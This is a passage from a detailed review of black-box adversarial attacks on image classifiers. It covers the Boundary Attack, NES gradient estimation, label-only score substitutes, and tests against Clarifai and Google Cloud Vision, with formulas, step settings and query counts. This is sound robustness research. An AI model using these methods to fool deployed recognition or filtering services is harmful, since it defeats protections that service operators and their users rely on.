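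Hayes and Danezis also tested their attack on Amazon Machine Learning. They uploaded MNIST, as Papernot and colleagues had done, and trained the attacking network on the scores that Amazon's model returned. This took 280,000 queries and cost $28. The model's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 61.3%. Papernot and colleagues had fooled the same service on 96.19% of images with 800 queries and no scores. The perturbations were not matched, but more queries and access to scores clearly don't guarantee a better attack. Hayes and Danezis attributed their modest result to Amazon's use of logistic regression, which they mistakenly described as non-differentiable. The scores of a logistic regression model change smoothly with every pixel.

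### Noisy and flat scores

Finite differences work only if the scores respond reliably to tiny changes. A defender could interfere with this by adding randomness to the model or by making its scores insensitive to small changes. *NATTACK* (2019) notes that researchers tested most black-box methods on undefended networks. Most early results therefore don't address this problem.

In the cat example, raising one pixel by a grey level and lowering it by a grey level gives two readings of $f$ that differ by 0.00004. If the service adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each reading, the noise in the difference is about 350 times as large as the signal. The attacker can repeat the pair of queries and average the differences. Averaging $n$ pairs reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about 125,000 pairs of queries for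 one pixel.

Averaging therefore restores the estimate in principle, but it is impractical when the attacker changes one pixel at a time and becomes practical when many change at once. If every pixel shifts by one grey level in a random direction, the two readings typically differ by 0.004, and about a dozen pairs are enough. A single random direction gives little information about any particular pixel, so the attacker combines the results from many. *AutoZOOM* (2018) and Ilyas and colleagues' 2018 attack, which uses natural evolution strategies, both average over several random directions. *AutoZOOM*'s analysis, however, concerns the error from testing too few directions, not noise added by a defender.

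If a small change to the image leaves the scores the same, repeating the query does not help, and the attacker has to make a larger change. For example, if the service rounds the cat's probability to two decimal places, the attacker would have to shift about 2,500 pixels in the right directions at once to move it by 0.01. Rounding also causes a problem for targeted attacks, because a probability of 0.0006% becomes zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

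Hayes and Danezis tested their attack on a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose scores stay constant until some pixel crosses a threshold. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient estimates from very small finite differences would usually be zero. The attacking network, which makes larger changes, still reduced the forest's accuracy from 95.2% to 29.1% at $\alpha = 10$.

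## The Boundary Attack and the naming of decision-based attacks, 2017

A hard label is even flatter than a random forest's scores, so finite differences are almost always zero. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that Carlini and Wagner's loss becomes a step function when the attacker has only labels, so an optimizer has no slope to follow. An attacker could train a surrogate on the labels or add random noise until the label changed, but the noise had to be large and obvious.

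In late 2017, Brendel and colleagues published the Boundary Attack, which finds very small perturbations for ImageNet networks from labels alone.

### Four classes of attack

Brendel and colleagues sorted attacks by the information the attacker uses. They mostly avoided the terms "white-box" and "oracle", complaining that "oracle" doesn't convey what the attacker gets from the model. For three of their four classes, they named a defence they considered easy to apply.

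| Class | What the attacker uses | Examples | Simple defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model itself | Fast gradient sign method, Carlini and Wagner | Hide the gradients |
| Score-based | Probabilities or logits | ZOO, local search | Add randomness, or flatten the scores around each input |
| Transfer-based | Training data for a surrogate | Transfer from an ensemble | Ensemble adversarial training |
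| Decision-based | The final decision, such as the top label | Boundary Attack | None named |

Brendel and colleagues define decision-based attacks as "direct attacks that solely rely on the final decision of the model". The word "direct" excludes attacks that use surrogates trained on the target's labels. They place Biggio and colleagues' PDF attack between the transfer-based and decision-based classes, because the attacker also has to know what kind of data the target learned from. The spam-filter attacks of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson and colleagues qualify as decision-based, but they work only on linear or convex-inducing classifiers.

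The same three researchers also wrote *Foolbox*, a Python library for testing models (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017). It sorts attacks into gradient-based, score-based and decision-based, with no class for transfer attacks. To run a transfer attack, the user combines one model's predictions with another model's gradients and applies an ordinary gradient-based attack. Transfer is therefore a way of obtaining gradients in Foolbox, rather than a separate kind of access as in the four-way scheme.

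Brendel and colleagues gave three reasons for studying decision-based attacks as a separate class. Real systems rarely reveal scores, so an attack that needs only labels is more relevant to them. The attacker also needs to know less than in a transfer attack, because neither the target's architecture nor its training data matters. Finally, simple defences should have less effect on an attacker who looks only at the label. They state this last reason as a fact in the abstract, but in the introduction they write only that decision-based attacks "have the potential to be much more robust" to standard defences.

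### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it toward the original, whereas most attacks on neural networks start from the original and change it until it is misclassified. Brendel and colleagues write that this inverts the logic of essentially all previous attacks, although Lowd and Meek's spammer and the watermark attackers had already worked in the same direction as the Boundary Attack.

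In an untargeted attack, the attacker starts from an image of random pixels and redraws it if the target model gives it the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker can start from any image that the model assigns to the chosen class.

Let $x$ be the original, $x_k$ the current image and $r_k$ the L2 distance between them. The attacker draws random Gaussian noise $u$, scales it to a fraction $\beta$ of that distance and adds it to the current image. The attacker then projects the result back onto the sphere of radius $r_k$ around the original:

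$$z = x_k + \beta\, r_k \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad s = x + r_k\, \frac{z - x}{\|z - x\|_2}.$$

The image $s$ is exactly as far from the original as $x_k$ was, but in a slightly different direction. Next comes a small step inward, by a fraction $\gamma$ of the distance:

$$x' = x + (1 - \gamma)(s - x).$$

The attacker sends $x'$ to the target. If the label is still wrong (or, in a targeted attack, still the chosen one), $x'$ becomes the new current image. Otherwise, the attacker discards $x'$ and draws new noise. Proposing random candidates and keeping only those that pass a test is called rejection sampling.

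For example, suppose the original is at (0, 0) in the plane and the target misclassifies every point whose first coordinate is greater than 1. The nearest misclassified points are just beyond (1, 0), at a distance of just over 1 from the original. The attack starts at (3, 4), at distance 5. A sideways step of 0.5, perpendicular to the line back to the original, leads to (2.6, 4.3). Projecting this onto the circle of radius 5 gives (2.59, 4.28), and moving 5% inward gives (2.46, 4.06), at distance 4.75. The first coordinate is still greater than 1, so the target still misclassifies the point and the attacker keeps it.

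A sideways step in the opposite direction would have led to (3.21, 3.50), also at distance 4.75. That point is closer to (1, 0), but the attacker cannot tell which point is better because the target would have returned the same label for both.

The label becomes informative only near the boundary. From (1.1, 3), a sideways step of the same relative size in the first direction crosses to the correct side, so the attacker rejects it. The full step in the other direction leads to (1.32, 2.73), which is closer to the original and still misclassified. These rejections steer the walk along the boundary toward (1, 0). At (1, 0), a step either way around the circle leaves the misclassified region, so the attacker can make no further progress.

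The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the attack. To adjust $\beta$, the attacker also tests the sideways image $s$ before moving it inward. If the current image lies on the boundary and the step is small enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of these sideways images should keep the wrong label. The attacker shortens the step when far fewer do and lengthens it when about half or more do. The attacker adjusts the inward fraction $\gamma$ according to how often the complete step succeeds, using a threshold such as 25%. The attack has converged when $\gamma$ approaches zero.

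Foolbox's documentation, *Decision-based attacks*, lists the default settings. Both fractions start at 1%, and each adjustment multiplies or divides them by 1.5. The attack runs for at most 5,000 iterations, with up to 25 trials in each.

In the plane, there are only two sideways directions to try. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and a random step typically has only about 1/388 of its length along any one direction, so almost all of the step is wasted even when that direction is a good one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes the attack's very low query efficiency to the "blindness" of this search. Rejected candidates also carry information about where the boundary lies, but the attacker uses them only to adjust the step sizes. Later label-only attacks made better use of this information.

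Because the attacker needs only a yes or no for each candidate, they can define "adversarial" as almost any condition that can be checked. Brendel and colleagues suggest requiring that the correct class drop out of the top $k$ labels, or that a speech recognizer's word error rate exceed some threshold.

### Comparison with white-box attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack's perturbations with those of three white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps toward the nearest class boundary. They tested the attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet.

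Their score is the squared L2 size of the perturbation divided by the number of input values, with pixels running from 0 to 1. A smaller score is better. The table gives the median score over the images for untargeted attacks, and each column has its own unit.

| Attack | MNIST ($10^{-3}$) | CIFAR-10 ($10^{-6}$) | VGG-19 ($10^{-8}$) | ResNet-50 ($10^{-8}$) | Inception-v3 ($10^{-8}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
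| Fast gradient sign method | 42 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 19 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 57 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 29 | 10 | 6.5 |

In the untargeted tests, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's attack everywhere except on MNIST, and DeepFool found even smaller ones on all three ImageNet networks. In the targeted tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack found smaller perturbations on all three networks tested. The Boundary Attack came close even though it uses only the model's labels, with perturbations 5% to 32% larger in L2 size.

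Cheng and colleagues dispute how closely the Boundary Attack matched Carlini and Wagner's attack. They write that Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with a single value of $c$, the constant that balances perturbation size against success, instead of searching for the best one. Brendel and colleagues say only that they used the original code's default settings. When Cheng and colleagues searched for $c$ separately for each image, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were on average 12% larger than Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST and 48% larger on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they were almost twice as large after about 261,000 queries, although the Boundary Attack had probably not converged by then.

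The ImageNet perturbations in the table are also smaller than an attacker could normally use. For ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median corresponds to a root mean square deviation (RMSD) of 0.08 grey levels out of 255. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the file would erase a change this small if it were spread evenly over the photograph. The same is true of the white-box results. The comparison is useful for measuring robustness because it shows how closely each method can approach the boundary, but an attacker would stop much earlier.

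The walk is not guaranteed to end at the smallest perturbation. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, it converged to two different minima, with five runs at each in the results they show. The squared distances were about $4.6 \times 10^{-8}$ and $9.9 \times 10^{-8}$, so the worse perturbation was almost 50% larger in L2 norm. The researchers call these distances similar and the attack very stable, but an attacker who ran it only once on this image could easily have ended up with the worse perturbation.

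Cheng and colleagues and *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* both object that the random walk has no guarantee of convergence. Cheng and colleagues proved one for their own label-only attack, assuming that the distance to the boundary changes smoothly with direction. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the number of steps needed to approach a stationary point, where small changes of direction no longer help. The worse of the two minima could be such a point, so such a guarantee would not have helped the unlucky attacker find the better one.

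The missing guarantee matters less to an attacker than to a developer who uses the attack to measure robustness. Every image the attacker keeps already fools the target, so stopping early only leaves a larger perturbation. For the developer, a walk that gets stuck makes the model look more robust than it is. Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and taking the smallest perturbation that any of them finds.

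### Queries in exchange for knowledge

The Boundary Attack needs no surrogate, training data or knowledge of the architecture, which supports the claim that decision-based attacks require less knowledge. However, it needs a very large number of queries. Brendel and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes each attack made through ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. Each forward pass corresponds to a query, and backward passes require white-box access.

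| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

The 1.2 million queries are for running the attack to convergence on one image. Reaching a barely visible perturbation takes far fewer. Brendel and colleagues show one untargeted attack at successive stages and report squared errors, which convert to the following RMSDs.

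| Queries | RMSD, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 0 (random noise) | 95 |
| 1,053 | 23 |
| 1,828 | 6.0 |
| 5,601 | 2.2 |
| 42,213 | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 0.3 |

More than 95% of the queries in a run to convergence therefore go toward improvements that nobody could see. However, this example seems to have gone unusually well. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) ran the public code for the Boundary Attack against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs. Their median perturbations correspond to an RMSD of 24 grey levels after 1,000 queries, 21 after 5,000 and 1.8 after 20,000. After 5,000 queries, the typical picture was still very noisy, whereas the printed example was already close to the original. They consider the attack impractical for real-world use because it needs so many queries, and they add that it minimizes only the L2 distance.

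Targeted attacks take longer. In one published example, the attack starts from a picture of a Dalmatian and moves toward one of a tiger cat while the target model still classifies the image as a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people see only the cat. In Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's targeted tests, the median perturbation was still about 27 grey levels after 20,000 queries.

In 2017, attacks that saw only labels did not clearly need more queries than attacks that saw scores. ZOO, a score-based attack, could use up to 384,000 queries on an ImageNet photograph, and its perturbations had an average RMSD of about 0.6. The Boundary Attack, which sees only labels, reached that level after 42,213 queries in the printed example. It is surprising that the two are comparable at all, although the networks and photographs may differ and one good run is weak evidence.

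Brendel and colleagues describe transfer attacks as needing information about the target's training data, but Liu and colleagues had fooled Clarifai without any, and Papernot and colleagues had needed only some hand-drawn digits and the labels the target returned. Brendel and colleagues acknowledge Papernot's result, but object that nobody had yet shown the method to work on complex images such as those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The objection was fair for ImageNet, but the ZOO comparison had already included successful surrogate attacks on CIFAR-10.

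Unlike an attack through a surrogate, the Boundary Attack takes thousands of new queries for each image, but it reliably produces the label the attacker chose. Needing to know less about the target is therefore an advantage only if queries are cheap and nobody notices them.

### A defence that hides gradients but not labels

Defensive distillation shows why an attacker who uses only labels can ignore some defences. The method adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax function:

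$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The developer trains the first network at a high temperature $T$, trains a second network on its probabilities at the same temperature, and then uses the second network at $T = 1$. Suppose $T$ is 20 during training and the second network's logits for cat, dog and rabbit are 40, 20 and 0. During training, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At $T = 1$, "cat" gets all but about two billionths of the total. The cross-entropy loss and its gradients are then almost zero, which leaves the fast gradient sign method without a usable direction. But changing $T$ doesn't change which logit is largest, so the label and the decision boundary stay the same.

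According to Brendel and colleagues, distillation initially appeared to cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. They ran the Boundary Attack on two distilled networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, using only the top label. The fast gradient sign method failed on both. With distillation, the Boundary Attack's median score rose only from $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ to $4.2 \times 10^{-3}$ on MNIST, and from $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 perturbation became about 50% larger in L2 norm, but at less than one grey level on average it would still be invisible.

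This is good evidence that hiding gradients does not stop a label-only attack. But Carlini and Wagner had already beaten distillation by using the logits, which restored the success rate to almost 100%, and Papernot and colleagues had beaten it with a surrogate model.

Brendel and colleagues also expected decision-based attacks to withstand randomness and robust training, but they tested neither. Flattened scores should be no obstacle, since the walk begins outside the flat region and depends only on which side of the boundary each image is on. Randomness is more of a problem, because the attack works right at the boundary, where a random model's outputs are least consistent. Suppose that just inside the correct region the model still gives a wrong label 5% of the time. The attacker will wrongly accept about one in twenty candidates there, and the walk will continue from an image that the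 model classifies correctly 95% of the time. Repeating each query would prevent most of these mistakes, but the attack would then need several times as many queries. Westfeld had run into similar inconsistencies near the boundary of the BOWS watermark detector.

If robust training moves the decision boundary further from ordinary images, the smallest perturbation that changes the label grows, whichever attack is used. A label-only attack could help a developer check whether training has moved the boundary or only made the gradients disappear.

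### The Clarifai brand and celebrity tests

Brendel and colleagues ran the attack on two models hosted by Clarifai to show that it works on deployed systems. One model recognized more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. They chose several photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to squares, shrank them to 100 by 100 pixels, and checked that Clarifai still identified each one correctly. They counted the attack as successful if the service returned a different brand or person, or none at all.

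They print five examples for each model. In all five celebrity examples, the model named someone else. The brand model labeled one image "Warner Brothers" and the other four "No Logo". Most of the brand examples therefore made the model miss a logo, which is probably easier than making it detect a different one.

The Clarifai models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For a few images, including the Shell and SAP logos, the squared error was around $10^{-7}$, about the same as on ImageNet. For most, it was between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, an RMSD of 8 to 25 grey levels, so the perturbations were 100 to 300 times larger in L2 norm. Brendel and colleagues describe the noise as slightly noticeable in some pictures, but most pairs of original and adversarial images as close to indistinguishable.

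They report neither a success rate nor the number of queries, so the larger perturbations could reflect either a more robust model or a walk that stopped early. They also give no baseline for random noise. Noise near the upper end of this range had changed some labels in Liu and colleagues' tests, so some of Clarifai's answers might have changed without any search.

The tests are also weaker evidence than they first appear for the claim that real systems rarely return confidence scores. Clarifai returned a score for each brand or person it identified, though not for every possible class, and Brendel and colleagues withheld these scores from their attack. They showed that labels were enough to fool a commercial service, but an attacker on this service would also have had the scores. MetaMind and Amazon had returned scores too, which also counts against the claim. Some systems, such as Google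 Photos, did give only a label, but Brendel and colleagues did not attack one, nor did they test the autonomous cars that they gave as their main example.

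## Attacks under limited queries and partial outputs, 2018

Clarifai returned a few scores along with its labels, which is more than the Boundary Attack uses and less than ZOO needs. Ilyas and colleagues defined narrower categories of query access to cover such cases and wrote an attack for each. They worked as LabSix, which IEEE Spectrum's *Hacked Dog Pics Can Play Tricks on Computer Vision AI* describes as an independent research group run by MIT students.

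### Three kinds of restricted access

Ilyas and colleagues use "black-box" to describe an attacker who can submit any input and receives the probability of every class. They then define three settings that restrict this attacker.

In the query-limited setting, the attacker receives the probability of every class but can send only a limited number of queries, for instance because each one takes time or money. In the partial-information setting, the target model returns scores for only the top $k$ classes, and these scores need not be probabilities. In the label-only setting, it returns the top $k$ labels in order, without scores. With $k = 1$, the attacker sees only a single hard label, as in the setting Brendel and colleagues had studied.

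The query-limited and partial-information attacks are score-based, and the label-only attack is decision-based. A query limit restricts how many queries the attacker can make, while the other two settings restrict what the model returns, so the three don't quite form a single scale. Most attackers on a real service would face both kinds of restriction at once.

Earlier papers often reported how many minutes or hours an attack took. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, the preprint that preceded the 2018 paper, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) left out running time because, they argued, it reflects the attacker's hardware more than the attack, and the number of queries is a more realistic measure.

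### A gradient from random directions

ZOO measures the slope of the score for one pixel value at a time. Ilyas and colleagues instead change every pixel at once, in random directions, using a form of natural evolution strategies (NES). NES is a family of methods for maximizing a function when only its values are available (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011, *Natural Evolution Strategies*).

Let $F(x)$ be the score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of the target class. Rather than maximize $F$ itself, the attacker maximizes its average over a cloud of images around $x$:

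$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[F(x + \sigma\delta)\big].$$

Here $\delta$ contains an independent standard normal number for each pixel value, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the cloud. The average is a slightly blurred version of $F$. To find its gradient, write $\theta = x + \sigma\delta$ for a nearby image and $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ for the probability density of drawing it:

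$$\nabla_x \int F(\theta)\, \pi(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta = \int F(\theta)\, \big[\nabla_x \log \pi(\theta \mid x)\big]\, \pi(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta.$$

This step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. It is useful because the right-hand side contains no derivative of $F$, only of the density, which the attacker chose. For this Gaussian cloud, $\log \pi$ is $-\|\theta - x\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(\theta - x)/\sigma^2$, or $\delta/\sigma$. The gradient of the average is therefore

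$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(x + \sigma\delta)\, \delta\big].$$

The attacker can estimate the gradient by shifting the input in random directions, querying the target model at each shifted input, and averaging the directions, weighted by the scores.

In this simple form the estimate is very noisy. If the score is close to 0.4 at every nearby image, all the weights are about 0.4 and the average consists mostly of random directions that have not yet cancelled out. The remedy comes from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They used NES to train networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots, adding the noise to the network's weights rather than to an image, and they drew directions in opposite pairs. With $n$ queries, the attacker draws $n/2$ directions and tries each one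 both ways:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n/2} \big[F(x + \sigma\delta_i) - F(x - \sigma\delta_i)\big]\, \delta_i.$$

Anything the two scores have in common now cancels. The bracket is approximately $2\sigma$ times the slope of $F$ along $\delta_i$, so the estimate averages random directions, each multiplied by the slope along it. NES is therefore a finite-difference method that uses random directions instead of single pixels.

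Suppose an image has two pixels and the true slopes are 3 and 1. Along the direction (1, −1) the slope is 3 − 1 = 2, which contributes (2, −2). Along (0.5, 1.5) the slope is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, which contributes (1.5, 4.5). The average is (1.75, 1.25). The sizes are wrong, but both signs are right, and the attack uses only the signs:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}\big(x_t + \eta \operatorname{sign}(\hat g_t)\big).$$

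The attack is projected gradient descent with an estimated gradient instead of the true one and a step size $\eta$ of 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues also added momentum.

### What 50 queries buy

Measuring the slope at every pixel value of an Inception-v3 input takes 536,406 queries. Ilyas and colleagues set $n$ to 50, so their estimate takes about one ten-thousandth as many, though the actual number may be twice that. Their text counts both members of each pair among the $n$ queries, but their printed algorithm draws $n$ directions and sends $2n$ queries. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) re-ran the released code in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* and give its default as 100 queries per gradient.

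However, a gradient estimated from 25 random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions is a poor approximation of the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between the two is typically about $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}$, or 0.01, and only slightly more than half of the estimate's signs are correct. If the score is roughly linear nearby, a step along these signs raises it by about 1% as much as a step along the true signs would.

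That is still a good result for 50 queries. An attacker who used them to test 25 pixel values one at a time would learn 25 signs with certainty, but changing only those values by the same amount would achieve less than 0.01% of the full step. Random directions do about a hundred times better because they change all 268,203 values and get slightly more than half of the signs right.

*Prior Convictions* proves that when an attack makes far fewer queries than the image has pixel values, the NES estimate is almost as well aligned with the gradient as the least-squares estimate. No method does better than least squares here if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Later attacks needed fewer queries because they used prior knowledge, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values.

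### Starting from the target class

When a service returns scores for only a few classes, the target class may not be among them, so the NES attack has no score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from an image of the target class. To have a photograph of skiers labelled "dog", they take a photograph of a dog and gradually change it to look like the photograph of the skiers, while keeping "dog" among the returned classes.

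At every stage, each pixel value must lie within $\epsilon_t$ of its value in the original skiing photograph. The attack begins with $\epsilon_t = 0.5$ and shrinks it to the final limit of 0.05. If a pixel is 0.2 in the skiing photograph and 0.9 in the dog photograph, it can be at most 0.7 at the start and at most 0.25 at the end. Shrinking $\epsilon_t$ forces the image toward the skiing photograph, which tends to lower the score for "dog", and the gradient steps raise the score again.

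In each round, the attacker uses NES to estimate the gradient of the target class's score, takes a trial step, clips the result to the current box and queries the target model. If the target class is still among the top $k$, the attacker keeps the new image and shrinks the box by 0.001. If not, the attacker tries shorter steps. When the shortest step fails, the attacker goes back to the previous image, widens the box and from then on shrinks it by half as much each time. The attack ends when the box has reached its final size and the target class is the top label.

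With the published settings, going from 0.5 to 0.05 takes at least 450 rounds. Each gradient takes 50 queries and each check takes one, so the attack needs about 23,000 queries even if every trial step succeeds. The schedule therefore accounts for much of the query count.

A larger $k$ gives the attacker more freedom, because the target class can temporarily fall in rank as long as it stays in the top $k$. With $k = 1$, it must remain the top label throughout. The procedure then resembles the Boundary Attack, which Ilyas and colleagues describe as concurrent work, but it uses the top label's score to choose steps that move the image deeper into the target class, while the Boundary Attack steps at random.

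### A score made from labels

When the service returns labels without scores, Ilyas and colleagues add noise to copies of an image and use the share that the target model puts in the target class as a substitute for the missing probability. This works because a little noise is less likely to change an image's label the farther the image is from the decision boundary.

The general version also uses the order of the labels. The attacker gives a noisy copy more points the higher the target class ranks among the top $k$, and averages the points over $m$ copies:

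$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} R(x + \mu\delta_j), \qquad R(x) = k - \operatorname{rank}(y_{\text{adv}} \mid x).$$

Here $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the target class, each entry of $\delta_j$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $\mu$ sets the size of the noise. Read literally, the formula for $R$ gives zero points to a top-ranked target class when $k = 1$. Under the plain description, a copy counts as 1 if it has the target label and 0 otherwise, which avoids this problem.

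Suppose $k = 1$, only one pixel matters, $\mu$ is 0.001, and the attacker sends 50 noisy copies of each image. If the image lies 0.0006 inside the "dog" region, a copy leaves the region whenever the noise is below −0.0006, which happens 20% of the time.

| Distance inside the "dog" region | Label of the image itself | Expected "dog" labels among 50 copies | Substitute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | dog | 35 | 0.7 |
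| 0.0006 | dog | 40 | 0.8 |
| 0.0008 | dog | 45 | 0.9 |
| 0.0020 | dog | 50 | 1.0 |

The label is the same in every row, but the substitute score shows which images are safer. The attacker can run the partial-information attack with $\hat S$ in place of the probability.

The example also shows two weaknesses. Once the image is further inside the boundary than the noise can reach, every copy keeps its label and the score stays at 1 in all directions, so the attacker gets a useful gradient only close to the boundary, where the shrinking box keeps pushing the image. The score is also uncertain because it comes from a small sample. The images at 0.0004 and 0.0008 differ by ten "dog" labels on average, but chance alone typically shifts that difference by about four.

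Estimating a gradient this way takes many queries because each evaluation of the score requires querying many noisy copies of an image. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 copies per image. With 50 images per NES estimate, one gradient takes 2,500 queries, compared with 50 when the service returns a score.

### Results on Inception-v3

Ilyas and colleagues tested all three attacks on an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet, using randomly chosen images and target classes. They limited perturbations to 0.05 in the L-infinity norm, or about 13 grey levels out of 255. For the partial-information and label-only attacks, they tested the hardest case, $k = 1$.

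| Setting | What each query returned | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | All 1,000 probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | Top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | Top label | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Copies of Ilyas and colleagues' paper give slightly different figures for these entries. One lists 11,650 queries, 93.7% and 2.8 million, while Juuti and colleagues quote 93.6% and 2.7 million.

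Limiting the attacker to the top score raised the median number of queries about fourfold, and removing that score raised it another 54-fold. The second factor is close to the 50 noisy copies needed for each evaluation, so the substitute score seems to guide the attack about as well as a real one but requires about fifty times as many queries.

The label-only row is based on only 100 images, so a measured success rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 94%, and the attack may be no less reliable than the partial-information attack. Its median query count is also above the stated limit of 1 million queries per attack. The label-only runs must have had a higher limit, which the paper doesn't give.

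"Query-limited" is a slightly misleading name for the first row because the test imposed no realistic limit on queries. *Prior Convictions* later ran the NES attack on the same network with a limit of 10,000 queries. The attack failed on 22.2% of images under an L-infinity constraint, even though it was untargeted and therefore easier. Successful attacks took 1,735 queries on average.

Median query counts also don't show how many queries the hardest images needed. The 2017 preprint reports the same 99.2% success rate for the attack with full probabilities, but a mean of 24,780 queries, more than twice the median in the table. With the top ten probabilities, its partial-information attack succeeded on 95.5% of images, with a mean of 104,342 queries.

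Ilyas and colleagues claim that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. ZOO used 3.9 million queries on the bagel photograph, about 340 times the median for NES, which is consistent with the claim, but that was one hard case. Ilyas and colleagues did not directly compare the two attacks, partly because the attacks use different norms for perturbation size.

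Juuti and colleagues independently tested the partial-information attack, running the released method with its default settings on the 100 photographs that Liu and colleagues had used for their transfer tests. They allowed up to 100,000 queries per photograph. On Inception-v3, the attack succeeded on 88% of the photographs, with an average of 44,158 queries per success. On three other ImageNet networks, it succeeded on 89% to 94%, with averages between about 29,000 and 35,000. It never succeeded within 1,000 queries on any of the four networks.

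These experiments changed the pixels by very small amounts, with $\sigma$ and $\mu$ both set to 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. If an attacker starts from an ordinary image file and saves each noisy copy in the same format, rounding to whole grey levels will remove all the label-only noise and about 95% of the changes that NES makes. An attacker who has to upload files would need larger noise, which might change the query counts.

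Finding an adversarial image takes far more queries if the image must still work when rotated. In the preprint, Ilyas and colleagues looked for images that would keep the target label when rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. They maximized the target label's average log probability over random rotations, with a perturbation limit of 0.1. On ten images, an average of 95.7% of the rotated copies received the target label, but each image took 3.78 million queries on average, even though the attack could see the full probabilities.

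### The Google Cloud Vision attack

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned up to ten labels per image. The confidence scores appeared to be neither probabilities nor logits. The attack could still use them because it only needs one label to stay on the list, with a score that rises as the image becomes a better example of that label.

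The paper shows one attack on a photograph of two skiers, for which the service had returned labels such as "skiing" and "ski" but none for a dog. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looks like the skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The perturbation limit was 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. The service also returned labels including "dog like mammal" at 87%, "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, so the attack replaced the skiing labels but left much of the scene's description intact.

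The preprint adds an untargeted example, also with a limit of 0.1. The attacker altered a photograph of a rifle to lower the highest score among all labels similar in meaning to "gun", so that a change from "weapon" to "firearm" would not count as a success. The altered image no longer received the original label.

Neither paper reports how many images Ilyas and colleagues tried, how often the attack failed or how many queries it took. LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) offered the original and altered images for download, so anyone could check the result by submitting them to Google's demonstration page, but the result is a single successful targeted attack.

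Ilyas and colleagues compare their 94% success rate with the 18% of Liu and colleagues' targeted images that transferred to Clarifai, a commercial service, while acknowledging that their own method needs many more queries. But they measured the 94% on Inception-v3 running on their own computer, and they have no success rate for a commercial service.

Juuti and colleagues estimate that the skiing example took about 20,000 queries, based on roughly 170 gradient estimates. When they submitted the published image in March 2019, Google had retrained its model, which no longer misclassified the image.

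## What "black-box" meant in these papers and what it left unstated

An attack that takes thousands of queries works only if the target stays the same throughout. Real targets can change, as Google's did when retraining made the skiing image useless. None of the main papers of 2016 to 2018 made an unchanging target part of its definition of "black-box". Their definitions mostly concerned what the attacker sees and knows, and they disagreed about what that was.

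### Five definitions

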